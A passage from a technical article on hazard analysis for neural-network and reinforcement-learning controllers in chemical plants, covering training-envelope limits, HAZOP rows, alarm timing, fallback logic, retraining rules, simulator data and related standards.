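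Nothing in the method keeps the action inside the envelope. The bowl-shaped cost has a single lowest point, but that point may lie at a coolant temperature the plant has never used. A small step size limits each correction, and Durkin and colleagues had to tune it because large steps caused overshoot and instability. The cost measures only distance from the target and includes no safety limit. The researchers call the method a safety layer, but their evidence is that it improved tracking in a simulator where the corrected runs stayed within safe temperatures.

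The results for implicit Q-learning also weaken the case for *HOFLON*. Implicit Q-learning came close to the best logged startup in this paper, where it used neural networks, but scored only a little above the logged average in *HOFLON*, where it used decision trees. The two papers also used different rewards, loop tunings and forms of action, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Still, HOFLON's margin over implicit Q-learning may be partly due to a weak implementation of it in that paper.

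### Evidence from real equipment

Durkin and colleagues note that reinforcement learning remains rare on real industrial processes. One 2026 hardware test comes from fusion research. Sonker and colleagues trained a controller to regulate how fast plasma rotates at each distance from its centre, using records of about 18,000 experiments at DIII-D in San Diego. DIII-D is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields.

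Each experiment lasts a few seconds, and Sonker and colleagues used only the steady middle phase, which corresponds to steady production in a plant. They trained 25 neural networks to predict the plasma's behaviour, then trained a policy on these models by trial and error, using a different network to simulate each experiment. A policy that relies on one network's mistake will usually do badly on another network. Switching networks is therefore another defence against model exploitation, and it needs no explicit penalty.

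Sonker and colleagues also tested methods that penalize unfamiliar actions or uncertain predictions. The policy trained across the 25 models had a tracking error of 29.5, compared with 36.5 for plain imitation. Two penalty-based methods came close, at 32.1 and 33.0, but others had errors above 80, and they conclude that such penalties made the controllers too cautious. In Chan and colleagues' reactor, however, removing the penalty was disastrous. The tokamak comparison doesn't settle whether penalties help, because Sonker and colleagues scored every method in the learned models, where a policy that exploited an error shared by all 25 would have scored well.

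They then ran the chosen policy on the tokamak and reported promising tracking. This is stronger evidence than any simulation, but it only covers familiar conditions. The team based the experiment on an earlier one with stable, well-understood settings, and chose training targets that the machine had already reached in the same session. The test did not include plasma startup or shutdown.

Even so, the policy's inputs differed slightly from its training data. The training records contained carefully reconstructed plasma profiles that are not available in real time, so on the machine the policy received estimates from another neural network. Those estimates were too noisy to train on, so the team trained on the reconstructed profiles and added random noise to the inputs to make the policy less sensitive to the difference. A controller trained on laboratory results and then run on readings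 from an online analyser would face the same mismatch, even in steady production.

Older experience from a working plant points to the training data as the main concern. In McMillan's discussion, the engineer Hunter Vegas describes using a neural network to control the level in a distillation column so unstable that operators ran it by hand. Data from calm periods taught the network only calm behaviour, so he trained it on upsets and tested it on new ones. He also found that the position of the pressure valve was a more useful input than the pressure, which the valve kept almost constant. The system worked very well after four rounds of training. By then Vegas had learned enough about the column to think that a conventional controller with a feedforward correction could probably have done the same job.

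## Treating the edge of the training envelope as a deviation

Engineers who can compute when a neural controller is operating outside its training data still have to decide who acts on the result. They could give it to the HAZOP team, which would list leaving the training envelope on its worksheet alongside deviations such as "more temperature" and work out the causes, consequences and safeguards. However, it is debatable whether crossing the edge of a dataset counts as a deviation.

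### The argument and its objections

The case for treating it as one has three steps:

1. A deviation is a departure from the intended operation.
2. Engineers intend the controller for the conditions that its training data cover.
3. Leaving those conditions is therefore a deviation.

A deviation normally concerns the process, and Rausand defines it as a way in which process conditions may depart from the design intent. A training envelope describes a dataset instead. A planned grade change that the plant has never made is therefore outside the envelope without being a deviation, while the routine overfilling at Texas City was a deviation that would count as inside the envelope.

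This objection is correct if the team is studying the reactor, but weaker if the team is studying the controller. Rausand notes that engineers have extended HAZOP to software, and the parameters he lists include "signal" and "control". If the controller is the node, its conditions are the inputs it receives and the moves it proposes. An unfamiliar input is then a deviation in the ordinary sense, if someone has specified the intended inputs.

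The weakness of the second step is that few plants will have specified the regimes a controller is meant to cover. Engineers install a controller to run startups and grade changes as well as production, then train it on whatever data the historian holds. HOFLON often operated outside its training data while outperforming the logged startups. If its intended operation had been limited to that data, much of the improvement would have counted as deviation.

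The second step becomes true if the specification allows the controller to act only when the current readings and the proposed move pass the envelope test. Engineers typically cannot verify how a model behaves on inputs from outside its training distribution, according to *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged reissue of the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469. Acceptance tests on recorded data therefore give no assurance about the controller's moves on such inputs, which is a good reason to write the limit into the specification.

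Even with a written limit, knowing that the plant has crossed it does not establish what the consequence will be. A reactor far hotter than any in the record and one far colder can be equally distant from the data, yet they need opposite control moves. The team therefore needs to work out which valve the controller might move the wrong way and what the reactor would do next, because "unpredictable control action" is too vague an entry under consequences.

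### Three ways to record a crossing

| Treatment | Entry for the reactor | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deviation in its own right | "Other than the intended inputs", on a row for the controller | The team has to settle detection and fallback, even if temperature and pressure are normal | The consequences can stay vague |
| A cause of ordinary deviations | "Controller extrapolates", among the causes of "more temperature" | The row already has physical consequences | The entry is easily lost among the other causes |
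| A condition for re-examining other deviations | "Cooling water fails while the controller is off-support" | The team finds dangerous combinations | It takes a lot of time |

Listing a crossing of the training envelope's edge only as a cause of other deviations is not enough. The "more temperature" row already includes defective control as a cause, so adding another with the same consequences and safeguards would change nothing. A single crossing can also produce two deviations at once, such as more initiator and a warmer jacket, and a team that examines them on separate rows may judge each one harmless.

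Rausand lists several modes of operation, including reduced throughput and commissioning, for teams to consider at each node, so there is precedent for re-examining every deviation in each regime. But the work multiplies with the number of regimes. If the reactor has 20 meaningful deviations and six regimes, the team has 120 cases to examine, which takes 18 hours at nine minutes each, roughly the pace of the Phillips procedure study.

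Rausand classifies safeguards by whether they identify a deviation, compensate for it, prevent it, stop it escalating or relieve the process. A neural controller compensates, so the team can save time by finding the worksheet rows that credit the controller with compensating and crossing out that credit. If there are six such rows, the team has 36 cases to review, which takes about five and a half hours.

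It seems best to add one row per regime for crossing the edge of the training envelope, then recheck every row that relies on the controller. The new row specifies how the plant detects the crossing and what takes over. The recheck shows whether the remaining safeguards are enough.

### Six rows for the reactor

The worksheet below covers the polymerisation reactor, with the neural controller as the node. The intended operation is to set the initiator feed and jacket temperature under conditions like those recorded with the present line-up. The guide word is "other than" throughout, and the deviation is that the inputs or proposed moves are unlike the recorded ones. Rausand's worksheet has no separate column for detection, but one is useful here because detecting that the envelope's edge has been crossed doesn't stop the crossing. All entries are illustrative.

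| Regime | Cause | Consequence | How the plant detects the crossing | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Steam pressure drops just after the initiator starts, and the reactor cools to 330 K | Initiator builds up and reacts in a rush when the steam returns: more temperature | Total initiator fed, compared with recorded startups at the same temperature | High-temperature trip | Control engineer: make the basic control system stop the initiator pump below 335 K |
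| Shutdown | Operators ramp down the feeds with the controller still engaged | Polymer concentration falls, and the controller adds initiator to a reactor that is about to stand full: more temperature | Feed rates below any in the production data | Procedure step that closes the initiator valve; high-temperature trip | Operations: make the "start shutdown" command disengage the controller |
| Grade change | An order requires one of the 24 changes that the plant has never made | The controller warms the jacket before the old initiator has reacted away: off-specification product, or more temperature | Check against the coverage table before the change; distance to recorded rows during it | Jacket limits in the basic control system; high-temperature trip | Planner: reach the new grade through the usual sequence, or use the old program |
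| Feed switch | A new supplier's monomer contains less inhibitor, the additive that stops it polymerising in storage | Faster reaction at the same initiator feed: more temperature | Supplier's name on the delivery record, because the readings look ordinary at first | Laboratory test of each delivery; high-temperature trip | Laboratory: enter the supplier and test result where the envelope check can use them |
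| Emergency depressuring | The high-temperature trip opens the flare valve | Boiling cools the liquid, and the controller heats the jacket in response: more vapour, slower fall in pressure | Trip signal | Safety system holds the initiator valve shut and the flare valve open | Instrument engineer: wire the trip signal to disengage the controller |
| Loss of cooling water | The jacket pump or the site's water supply fails | The controller asks for a colder jacket, which has no effect, and keeps feeding initiator: runaway | Low jacket flow | Low-flow trip that stops both feeds; high-temperature trip | Process engineer: calculate the peak temperature after the trip |

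In the last three rows, a signal other than the distance to recorded data gives the earliest warning. The feed switch shows why a hazard study has to come before the numerical test. Monomer with less inhibitor can give the same flow, temperature and concentration readings as the old supply until the reaction speeds up. An envelope based on those readings can't detect the change before then, but a chemist on the HAZOP team could think of the inhibitor.

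The plant can replace an unrecorded grade change with a series of recorded ones. The six recorded changes form a loop through all six grades, so the plant can reach any grade from any other in at most five steps. Each extra step produces some hours of intermediate product. A manager who wants to avoid this can let operators make the change directly, which also adds an episode to the historian.

### How much time an alarm leaves

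A crossing alarm is useful only if the plant can recover before the reactor reaches a dangerous condition. Detection, transfer and response take up that time:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{transfer}}+t_{\text{respond}}<\frac{T_{\text{trip}}-T_{\text{edge}}}{r}$$

$T_{\text{edge}}$ is the temperature at which the reactor leaves the envelope, $T_{\text{trip}}$ is the trip point and $r$ is the heating rate. The calculation uses the trip point instead of the safe operating limit because the plant relies on its last automatic protection if the reactor reaches the trip point before the response is complete.

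If the simulated reactor lost its cooling at 350 K, there would be plenty of time to respond, because the 4 kW that the jacket normally removes would warm it by only about 0.1 K a minute at first. A production reactor makes more polymer per cubic metre and heats faster. If it leaves the envelope at 353 K and warms by 1.5 K a minute, it reaches a trip set at 365 K in 12/1.5 = 8 minutes.

Detection takes up to 3 minutes if the plant samples every minute and raises the alarm after three flagged readings in a row. Transferring control takes 1 minute. It takes perhaps 10 minutes for the operator to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and act, and for the temperature to stop rising.

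| Arrangement | Detection | Transfer | Response | Total | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm to the operator | 3 min | 1 min | 10 min | 14 min | 8 min |
| Alarm to the operator, instant detection | 0 | 1 min | 10 min | 11 min | 8 min |
| Automatic fallback | 3 min | 1 min | 2 min | 6 min | 8 min |

The operator alarm is 6 minutes too slow, and even instant detection would not make it adequate. If the trip failed, the reactor would reach an estimated 374 K after 14 minutes, only 1 K below its safe operating limit. The actual temperature would be higher because the heating rate increases with temperature.

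Moving the boundary doesn't help either, because giving the operator 14 minutes at this heating rate would require an alarm at 344 K, which is below the normal production temperature. An operator alarm at 353 K is adequate only if the reactor heats more slowly than 12/14 = 0.86 K a minute. For faster upsets, the plant needs an automatic fallback, and the alarm should serve only to inform the operator.

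A fixed temperature is also a crude boundary, since a slow drift leaves more time than a fast rise. The software can instead project the temperature 6 minutes ahead, which is the time the automatic fallback needs, and start the fallback when the projection reaches 365 K. At 1.5 K a minute this happens at 356 K, and at 0.5 K a minute at 362 K. The Bureau of Indian Standards text similarly requires that, for systems that respond slowly, the decision to switch come early enough for the back-up controller to reach a safe state without breaking a limit on the way.

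The software can detect an unfamiliar move much earlier than an unfamiliar state, because it can test a move before sending it. At the 30-minute interval that Chan and colleagues use, a jump to a 400 K jacket could take the reactor past the trip point between two checks. Testing the move first lets the software reject it without delay. Upsets that start in the plant still need a check that runs much more often than the controller.

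### What takes over

Once the plant detects that it has crossed the edge of the training envelope, it needs a fallback. A fallback is easiest to design for steady production, when the basic loops are in automatic and the reactor is near its setpoint. Startup is harder. Suppose the reactor is at 342 K, the jacket is at 344 K and the initiator has just started. The neural controller is writing both outputs directly, so the basic loops are in manual. The operator is on the radio, checking a valve with a colleague.

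Holding the last output is the simplest response and suits a brief sensor glitch in steady production. During a startup, the initiator feed and jacket temperature that were right a minute ago may soon be wrong, so a frozen output is safe only while the reactor would have stayed steady anyway.

*Hand over to basic control.* If the loops are in manual, disengaging the neural controller merely freezes the outputs, whatever the display says about basic control. The fallback logic has to switch the loops to automatic, and doing so carelessly can be worse than holding. Suppose the temperature loop's gain is 3 and its integral term still holds 338 K from the last production run. With a setpoint of 350 K, the loop's first output would be

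$$3\times(350-342)+338=362\ \text{K}$$

That would raise the jacket by 18 K just as the reaction is starting. The usual fix, bumpless transfer, sets the setpoint to the current temperature and the integral term to the current output, so the jacket starts at 344 K and the loop's setpoint is 342 K. The concentration loop would measure hardly any polymer and open the initiator feed fully, so the logic should instead leave that loop in manual and stop the initiator pump.

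One response is to hand control to the operator. In their Chemical Processing article, Ostrowski and Keim point out that transient operations need more human involvement, and that operators and procedures are often the main protection against an incident. A handover during a transient therefore adds work for someone who is already busy. The operator also needs time to read what the controller was doing and why it handed over. This response suits slow problems, such as drifting product quality, and startups for which the plant has put a second operator on the panel.

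To move the plant to a safe state, the logic stops the initiator and monomer feeds, keeps the solvent and stirrer running, and cools the jacket. This protects the reactor but leaves unreacted monomer and some initiator inside. The crew must then restart a part-filled reactor, which is another regime the hypothetical plant has never recorded. Going to the safe state at the first flag would also abort nearly every startup, because a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary minutes flags about 43 minutes in a 72-hour startup.

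These responses work best in order of severity. The software first refuses an unfamiliar move and holds the last output for a minute or two. If the crossing persists, basic control takes over with settings prepared for startup. If the temperature projection still reaches the trip point, the logic moves the reactor to the safe state. The operator gets a message at each step, and only the operator can re-engage the neural controller. Without that rule, control would switch back and forth whenever the reactor hovered at the edge of the envelope.

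The choice of fallback also depends on the equipment. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives powering off as an example of a failsafe action. That might suit a robot arm, but switching off this reactor's cooling pump would start a runaway.

### When the trip comes first

Emergency depressuring is too fast for the sequence above, and the envelope test may not detect it. If a vessel's pressure falls exponentially from 30 to 20 bar gauge in 15 minutes, it is still about 27.7 bar gauge after 3 minutes, which may be within the ordinary range. If the engineer kept the rows from the hypothetical plant's two recorded depressurings for training, the test may also count a new depressuring as inside the envelope.

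In both cases the controller would stay engaged while the safety system vents the reactor. The trip shuts the initiator valve but may not act on the jacket. Boiling then cools the liquid below setpoint, so the controller heats the jacket, which produces more vapour and slows the fall in pressure.

The trip signal should therefore disengage the neural controller, put the jacket on full cooling and switch the pressure loop to manual. The safety system already produces this signal when it opens the flare valve, so detection takes no extra time. The signal should latch so that the controller stays off until an operator resets it. The manual depressuring button should have the same effect as an automatic trip.

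Signals should pass only from the safety system to the controller. Suppose the trip fails on 1 demand in 100 and the envelope check misses 1 dangerous situation in 10. If the trip acts alone, it fails 1% of the time. If it waits for the envelope check to agree, it works only when both work, and the failure rate is

$$1-0.99\times0.90=10.9\%$$

That is 11 times worse. The check can miss a danger because the situation is familiar, as at Texas City, or because it uses the same faulty readings as the controller, as might have happened at Tosco Avon. A trip triggered by a single high temperature does not depend on whether the data are familiar.

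A plant can also make the trip depend on the envelope check without wiring them together, for example by testing the trip less often because the check now gives early warning. The team shouldn't use the check to justify weakening the trip. The trip has to protect the plant even when the neural controller is operating outside its training data and the envelope check has failed.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text assigns usage level C to AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the plant needs the safety system. Level D is for AI separated enough from the safety function that it cannot affect it. A neural process controller belongs in level C, even if it shares no hardware with the trip. If the controller raises demands on the trip from one every ten years to one a year, a trip that fails 1 time in 100 would let a dangerous event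 through every 100 years on average instead of every 1,000.

### Retraining moves the boundary

The HAZOP rows and the timing calculation apply to one training envelope, and retraining changes that envelope. Suppose an engineer retrains the controller in October 2026 on the latest two years of data. That window excludes all data from the old cooling pump, but it also excludes the only startup after maintenance, which took place in May 2024 with the new pump. Startup after maintenance then changes from thin to missing in the coverage table, while the controller's score in steady production may well improve.

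Retraining can also widen the envelope, because the new training data include rows that the controller itself produced, some slightly beyond the old edge. If each monthly retraining raises the edge by 1 K, it goes from 353 K to 357 K in four months. At 1.5 K a minute, the time to the trip then falls from 8 minutes to 5.3, which is less than the 6 that the automatic fallback needs, without anyone having decided to accept the shorter time.

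One sensible rule is to let retraining shrink the approved region automatically but never extend it. The software would require a state or move to fall within both the new envelope and the one the HAZOP team reviewed. Extending the region would change the alarm boundary, so it would need a new management-of-change review. The reviewers would replay a fixed set of test episodes, at least one for each HAZOP row, compare when the old and new versions detect the crossing, and recalculate the time available.

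Official sources differ on retraining. In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies in seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises owners to keep refining models with new plant data, after validation in simulation. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. In its example classification, AI at level C may learn only offline, during development, so a controller that retrains itself while running, as Skeirik's patent describes, would not qualify. The two positions are compatible if every retrained version goes through review before installation and the plant keeps the last approved version ready to reinstall.

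### What official guidance covers

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners supports most of the arrangements described here. It advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to provide failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual control. It also advises them to add the new ways an AI system can fail, and how to bypass it, to their existing safety procedures. The HAZOP rows are one way to do that. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the thresholds to each owner.

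The advice to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop is harder to apply. The agencies warn that when AI acts directly on control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. But if the neural controller moves the valves every minute, a human would have to approve 1,440 sets of moves a day and would soon do so by habit. Human approval fits better at less frequent decisions, such as engaging the controller, starting an unfamiliar grade change or accepting a retrained network. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills, which they need when control falls back to the operator.

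The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives more design detail, describing a back-up controller built without AI and a separate supervisor that keeps the AI's outputs within safe limits. It also notes that simple output limits can be so tight that the AI just imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for installing it. For a plant, this is an argument against drawing the envelope as tightly as possible.

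It divides AI into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no sufficient methods are known. Deep learning models are likely to fall in class II or III, so there may be no accepted way to show that even a level C controller is safe enough. Strong separation would move the controller to level D, but this is difficult to achieve when the controller operates the reactor's valves.

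Binding requirements are still in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, has a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The draft covers class I algorithms, and class II algorithms if they also meet a new ISO/IEC specification, TS 22440. The first part of TS 22440 covers non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to the project description from DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. An ordinary trip guarding a neural controller is one such function. The comment period on the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

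IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. The set that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains the 2016 edition of the standard's main part, with a 2017 amendment. That edition is older than all the AI guidance described here, so a HAZOP team that puts the training envelope on its worksheet will have to justify its own boundary and response times.

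## Supplying data for missing regimes or excluding them

### How long the plant would take to record enough

When the coverage table shows a gap, engineers can try to fill it with data or keep the neural controller out of that regime. The choice depends first on how often the regime occurs. Durkin and colleagues trained *HOFLON* on 100 simulated startups, and a large unit that starts up once every two years would take 200 years to record that many.

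| Regime | Interval | Time to record 14 episodes | Time to record 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup of a large continuous unit | 2 years | 28 years | 200 years |
| Emergency depressuring, at the hypothetical plant's rate | 2.5 years | 35 years | 250 years |
| One particular grade change, on a line that changes grade weekly and cycles through six grades | 6 weeks | 1.6 years | 11.5 years |
| Any crude switch at a refinery | 3 days | 6 weeks | 10 months |

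The threshold for "covered" in the coverage table is fourteen episodes. The interval in the last row comes from *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), by the Japanese Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. An experienced operator spends about half a day on each switch, adjusting more than ten parameters at once.

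Waiting for the historian to record enough examples is reasonable for crude switches and for grade changes in the usual order. It is impractical for startups, because few units go the necessary 28 years without a new pump or catalyst, and episodes from before such a change may no longer represent how the unit behaves.

A plant that changes grade every week can also have little data on any one change, because its changes are spread over many pairs of grades. *HOFLON*'s paper-machine task used 100 simulated changes between the same two grades. The underlying study had seven grades, which allow 42 different changes. A machine that changed grade weekly and made each of the 42 equally often would take about 80 years to record one of them 100 times. However, data from one change can be informative about similar changes, as the Chevron reactor showed.

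### Re-weighting and pooling

Giving the rows of a rare regime more weight corrects an imbalance in training, but adds no evidence. Some methods also weight recorded moves by how well they turned out. In implicit Q-learning the weight is $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$, where $Q$ is the estimated value of the recorded move, $V$ is the value expected in that state and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour the better moves. Suppose that three startups passed through the same state and that the exponents are 2, 0 and −2. The weights are then 7.4, 1 and 0.14, and the effective number of startups is

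$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}=1.3$$

If the historian data contain only one startup, re-weighting it would make the network learn almost entirely from that startup. Re-weighting suits regimes such as crude switches, which have hundreds of episodes but fewer rows than production.

Pooling episodes from sister units does add evidence. Ten similar units that each start up every two years record 14 startups in under three years. The difficulty is that the units differ. Suppose an engineer wants to know the average peak temperature in one unit's startups, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in peaks lies between units, with the rest between startups of the same unit. However many startups the sister units supply, for this purpose they are worth no more than

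$$\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

startups on the unit itself. That is nine startups if $\rho$ is 0.1 and only three if it is 0.25.

Engineers can reduce the differences between units by converting readings to physical terms before pooling the data. A reactor with twice the volume and the same shape has 21% less wall area per cubic metre. If the smaller reactor needs a jacket 12 K colder than its contents, the larger one needs a difference of about 15 K, so a network that copied the smaller reactor's jacket temperature would cool the larger one too little. Heat removed per cubic metre transfers better between the two. With ten units, for example, engineers can test this approach by training on nine and predicting the startups of the tenth.

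### Episodes from a simulator

A dynamic simulator solves equations that describe how a plant changes over time. An operator-training simulator connects one to a copy of the control-room screens so that crews can practise startups and emergencies. Either can simulate a hundred startups in far less time than a plant would take to perform them.

In their paper on action correction, Durkin and colleagues argue for training on historical data instead of simulators. They say that real behaviour is hard to simulate, so performance drops when the controller moves to the plant. Accurate dynamic models are also slow to run and expensive to build and maintain, so most processes don't have one. This is a good argument for regimes that the plant runs every week, but a startup that happens every two years leaves almost no historical data. Their own "historical" datasets came from a simulator.

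Simulated episodes can cover regimes the plant has never run, because mass and energy balances still hold there. A simulator can continue past the point where a trip would have ended a real episode, and show the reactor above 365 K with initiator still flowing. It can also include moves that no careful operator would make, or make a feed valve stick in 20 startups out of 100. Plant records will probably never contain enough of these cases to be useful.

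The main objection to simulated data is that engineers check a simulator against plant records, so they have tested it least in regimes the plant has never entered. The *HOFLON* simulator, for example, leaves out the thickening of the liquid as polymer builds up. Suppose the plant plans a grade with more polymer than any it has made, and the thickening cuts heat transfer through the wall by 30%. A jacket at 342 K would then remove 2.8 kW from the reactor at 350 K instead of 4 kW, and the reactor would warm by about 2 K an hour at first. If the concentrations stayed fixed, the reaction would also release more heat than the jacket removed at every higher temperature, so the reactor would keep warming unless the jacket was chilled further. A controller that responds to temperature would have hours to chill the jacket here, but less time in a larger production reactor.

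Running more simulated startups does not expose such an error, because all of them share it. Engineers often vary uncertain parameters, such as the heat-transfer coefficient, from run to run so that the controller learns to cope with a range of values. Bloor and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty from uncertainty about the model's structure. Varying the coefficient could have covered the thickening if someone had thought of it, but no coefficient will produce a reaction missing from the equations, such as the decomposition that destroyed the First Chemical column.

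In their advice on detecting early signs of abnormality, the Liaison Council's guidelines call for fully verifying any simulator that supplies data. One check is to feed the valve moves from recorded startups into the simulator and compare its temperatures with the recorded ones. A stricter check is to write down the simulator's prediction before the next startup and compare it with the result. Neither check can test the simulator in a regime the plant has never entered, but a simulator that fails on recorded startups is unlikely to be right about a loss of cooling.

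Some researchers train controllers in two stages, first on an approximate model and then on the real process. Bloor and colleagues describe a batch bioprocess study by Petsagkourakis and colleagues in which this approach outperformed nonlinear predictive control. It suits batch plants because each batch provides another training episode. In a continuous plant, a startup controller would get only one second-stage episode every two years.

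### Recording which data support the envelope

Simulated episodes extend the training envelope numerically by adding rows in empty regions. A state that was off-support then has close neighbours, so the support test accepts it. If the simulator is wrong in that region, the test has become worse, because it would have flagged the state before the simulated data were added.

It seems better to let simulated data extend a separate, less trusted region. Every training row should be labeled with its source, and the software should measure the distance to plant rows and to simulated rows separately.

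| Distance to plant rows | Distance to simulated rows | Support | What the controller may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Any | Plant | Run within its normal limits |
| Large | Small | Simulator only | Suggest moves for an operator to approve, or run within tighter limits |
| Large | Large | None | Nothing, because the fallback takes over |

Engineers should calculate the scaling for the plant test from plant rows alone, because simulated rows can have a much wider spread. If simulated jacket temperatures spread evenly from 280 to 400 K, their standard deviation is about 35 K, compared with 1 K in the steady production data used earlier. A jacket 20 K from normal is then 20 standard deviations away on the plant's scale but only 0.6 on the simulator's.

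Engineers can also update the labels. Each time the plant passes through a region covered only by the simulator, they can compare the measured temperatures with the predicted ones and add the episode to the plant rows. Operator approval is too slow for fast upsets, so for those the simulator-only region is mainly useful for testing the trip and the fallback.

### Physical equations with learned parts

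A hybrid model uses physical equations where they are well known and a learned part for the rest. For the reactor, the energy balance is

$$\rho c_p V\frac{dT}{dt}=F c_p\,(T_f-T)-UA\,(T-T_c)+q$$

The left side is the rate at which the contents store heat. The right side contains the heat that the feed brings in at temperature $T_f$, the heat that the jacket removes at temperature $T_c$, and the heat of reaction $q$. Engineers know the density $\rho$, heat capacity $c_p$, volume $V$ and feed rate $F$, and can measure the heat-transfer term $UA$, so a network only has to learn how $q$ depends on temperature and composition.

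A hybrid model, which combines physical equations with a learned part, helps with a loss of cooling that the plant has never had. The engineer sets the cooling jacket term to zero, and the equation gives the warming rate. The learned part still receives an ordinary temperature and composition, so its inputs are inside its training envelope even though the plant as a whole is in a new regime. For a hybrid model, the envelope test should cover the learned part's inputs, and engineers have to justify the equations separately.

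The learned part extrapolates once the reactor is hotter than any recorded run. Giving $q$ the standard exponential form for reaction rates, and fitting only its activation energy, lets the model extrapolate further before its errors become large. If the fitted energy is 5% too high, the predicted heat release at 375 K is 10% too high. The ideal ReLU network in the earlier comparison was 29% too low at that temperature, and underestimating heat release is more dangerous than overestimating it. Neither model would predict the heat from a reaction that starts only at high temperature.

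Durkin and colleagues cite industrial plants that use such hybrids as virtual sensors, which calculate a quantity that nobody measures continuously, and to improve predictions during polymer grade changes. Grade changes happen often enough for engineers to check the hybrid regularly, but its predictions for a loss of cooling would rest on the equations and whatever laboratory tests support them.

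### Separate controllers, or none

Training a separate controller for each regime keeps production rows from dominating the training data for the others. An engineer can also retrain the production controller without changing the startup controller that the HAZOP team reviewed. But the startup controller is still trained on only three startups, and the plant needs logic to choose between controllers. That logic has to use the line-up and the control modes, because the temperature during a hot restart can look the same as in steady production.

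The handoff between two controllers can also fall in a gap in the data. If the startup controller finishes at 345 K and the production controller's data begin at 348 K, neither has training data for the temperatures in between. The startup controller should keep control until the reactor has been inside the production envelope for some time.

One of the separate controllers can be conventional. Durkin and colleagues note in *HOFLON* that plants widely use procedural automation, which runs a startup as a programmed series of steps. They consider it unable to reproduce complex control trajectories, so it may be slower than a learned controller. But engineers can read every step, and a team can review the steps in a procedure HAZOP.

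The remaining option is to exclude the regime and keep the neural controller off during it. A 72-hour startup every two years takes 0.4% of the time, so the plant loses very little of the controller's benefit, and startups account for a disproportionately large share of accidents. Exclusion therefore looks like the right default for rare planned regimes. Weekly grade changes have plenty of data and produce off-specification material every time, so filling the gap in the training data is usually worth the work.

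The best way to exclude regimes is to list the permitted ones. The controller can then engage only when the line-up, modes and protections match a regime that the coverage table marks as covered. A list of forbidden regimes would let the controller run in any regime that nobody had thought to list. The historian should keep recording the excluded regimes, since data from periods when operators run the plant in them may later supply the missing training data.

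Emergencies are harder to exclude because they begin while the controller is running. If cooling water fails during steady production, the neural controller keeps operating the valves until something disengages it. Engineers therefore still need to know what it does in those first minutes, and a simulator is the only safe place to find out. Operators can also use the simulator to stay in practice for the regimes they now have to run by hand.

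### Judging a controller from logged data

Before a new controller touches the plant, engineers would like to know how it would have done. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from data recorded under the old control practice. The simplest method weights each recorded episode by how much more likely its moves would be under the new controller:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

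Here $G_i$ is the total reward of episode $i$, and each fraction compares the chances that the new and old practices would each make the recorded move $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

Suppose that in ten startups the crew began feeding initiator at 340 K twice, scoring 90 each time, and at 345 K eight times, scoring 70 each time. A new controller would always begin at 340 K. To estimate its average score, each startup at 340 K gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, because the crew chose that temperature in a fraction 0.2 of startups, and the others get zero. The estimate is (5 × 90 + 5 × 90)/10 = 90, which is sensible but depends on two startups.

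Now suppose the new controller would begin at 335 K, which no crew has ever done. Every recorded startup then gets a weight of zero, and the formula returns 0 simply because there is no data. The method is valid only if the old practice had some chance of making every move the new controller would make. An automatic loop violates this condition almost everywhere, because it computes a single output for each state and never makes any other move. Operators vary their moves, but nobody records the probabilities, so the engineer has to estimate those too.

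Long episodes make this problem worse because each episode's weight is the product of the fractions at every step. Suppose the old practice split 50:50 between two moves at each step and the new controller splits 61:39. The average squared weight grows by about 5% a step and exceeds 12,000 over the 200 steps of a *HOFLON* startup. A hundred recorded startups then give an effective sample size of less than a hundredth of one startup. The method is much more useful when there is one decision per episode, such as which of two standard recipes to use for a grade change.

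A second approach fits a value function to the log, much as offline reinforcement learning does, but scores the new controller's own move in each next state instead of the best possible move. This works better for long episodes, but its estimates for moves that nobody made are extrapolations and have the same weaknesses as any learned model outside its data. Doubly robust methods correct such a fitted estimate with the weighted episodes. In a regime with no episodes, they cannot make this correction, so the estimate is still an extrapolation.

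A single score for the whole plant and an average test error both hide differences between regimes. Engineers should therefore report both measures for each regime, and enter "unknown" for the score of a regime with no episodes.

### What deployed controllers cover

The best-documented plant deployments are in Japan, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from the companies involved. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, installed a reinforcement learning controller at Yokkaichi on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. According to Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level and recover waste heat.

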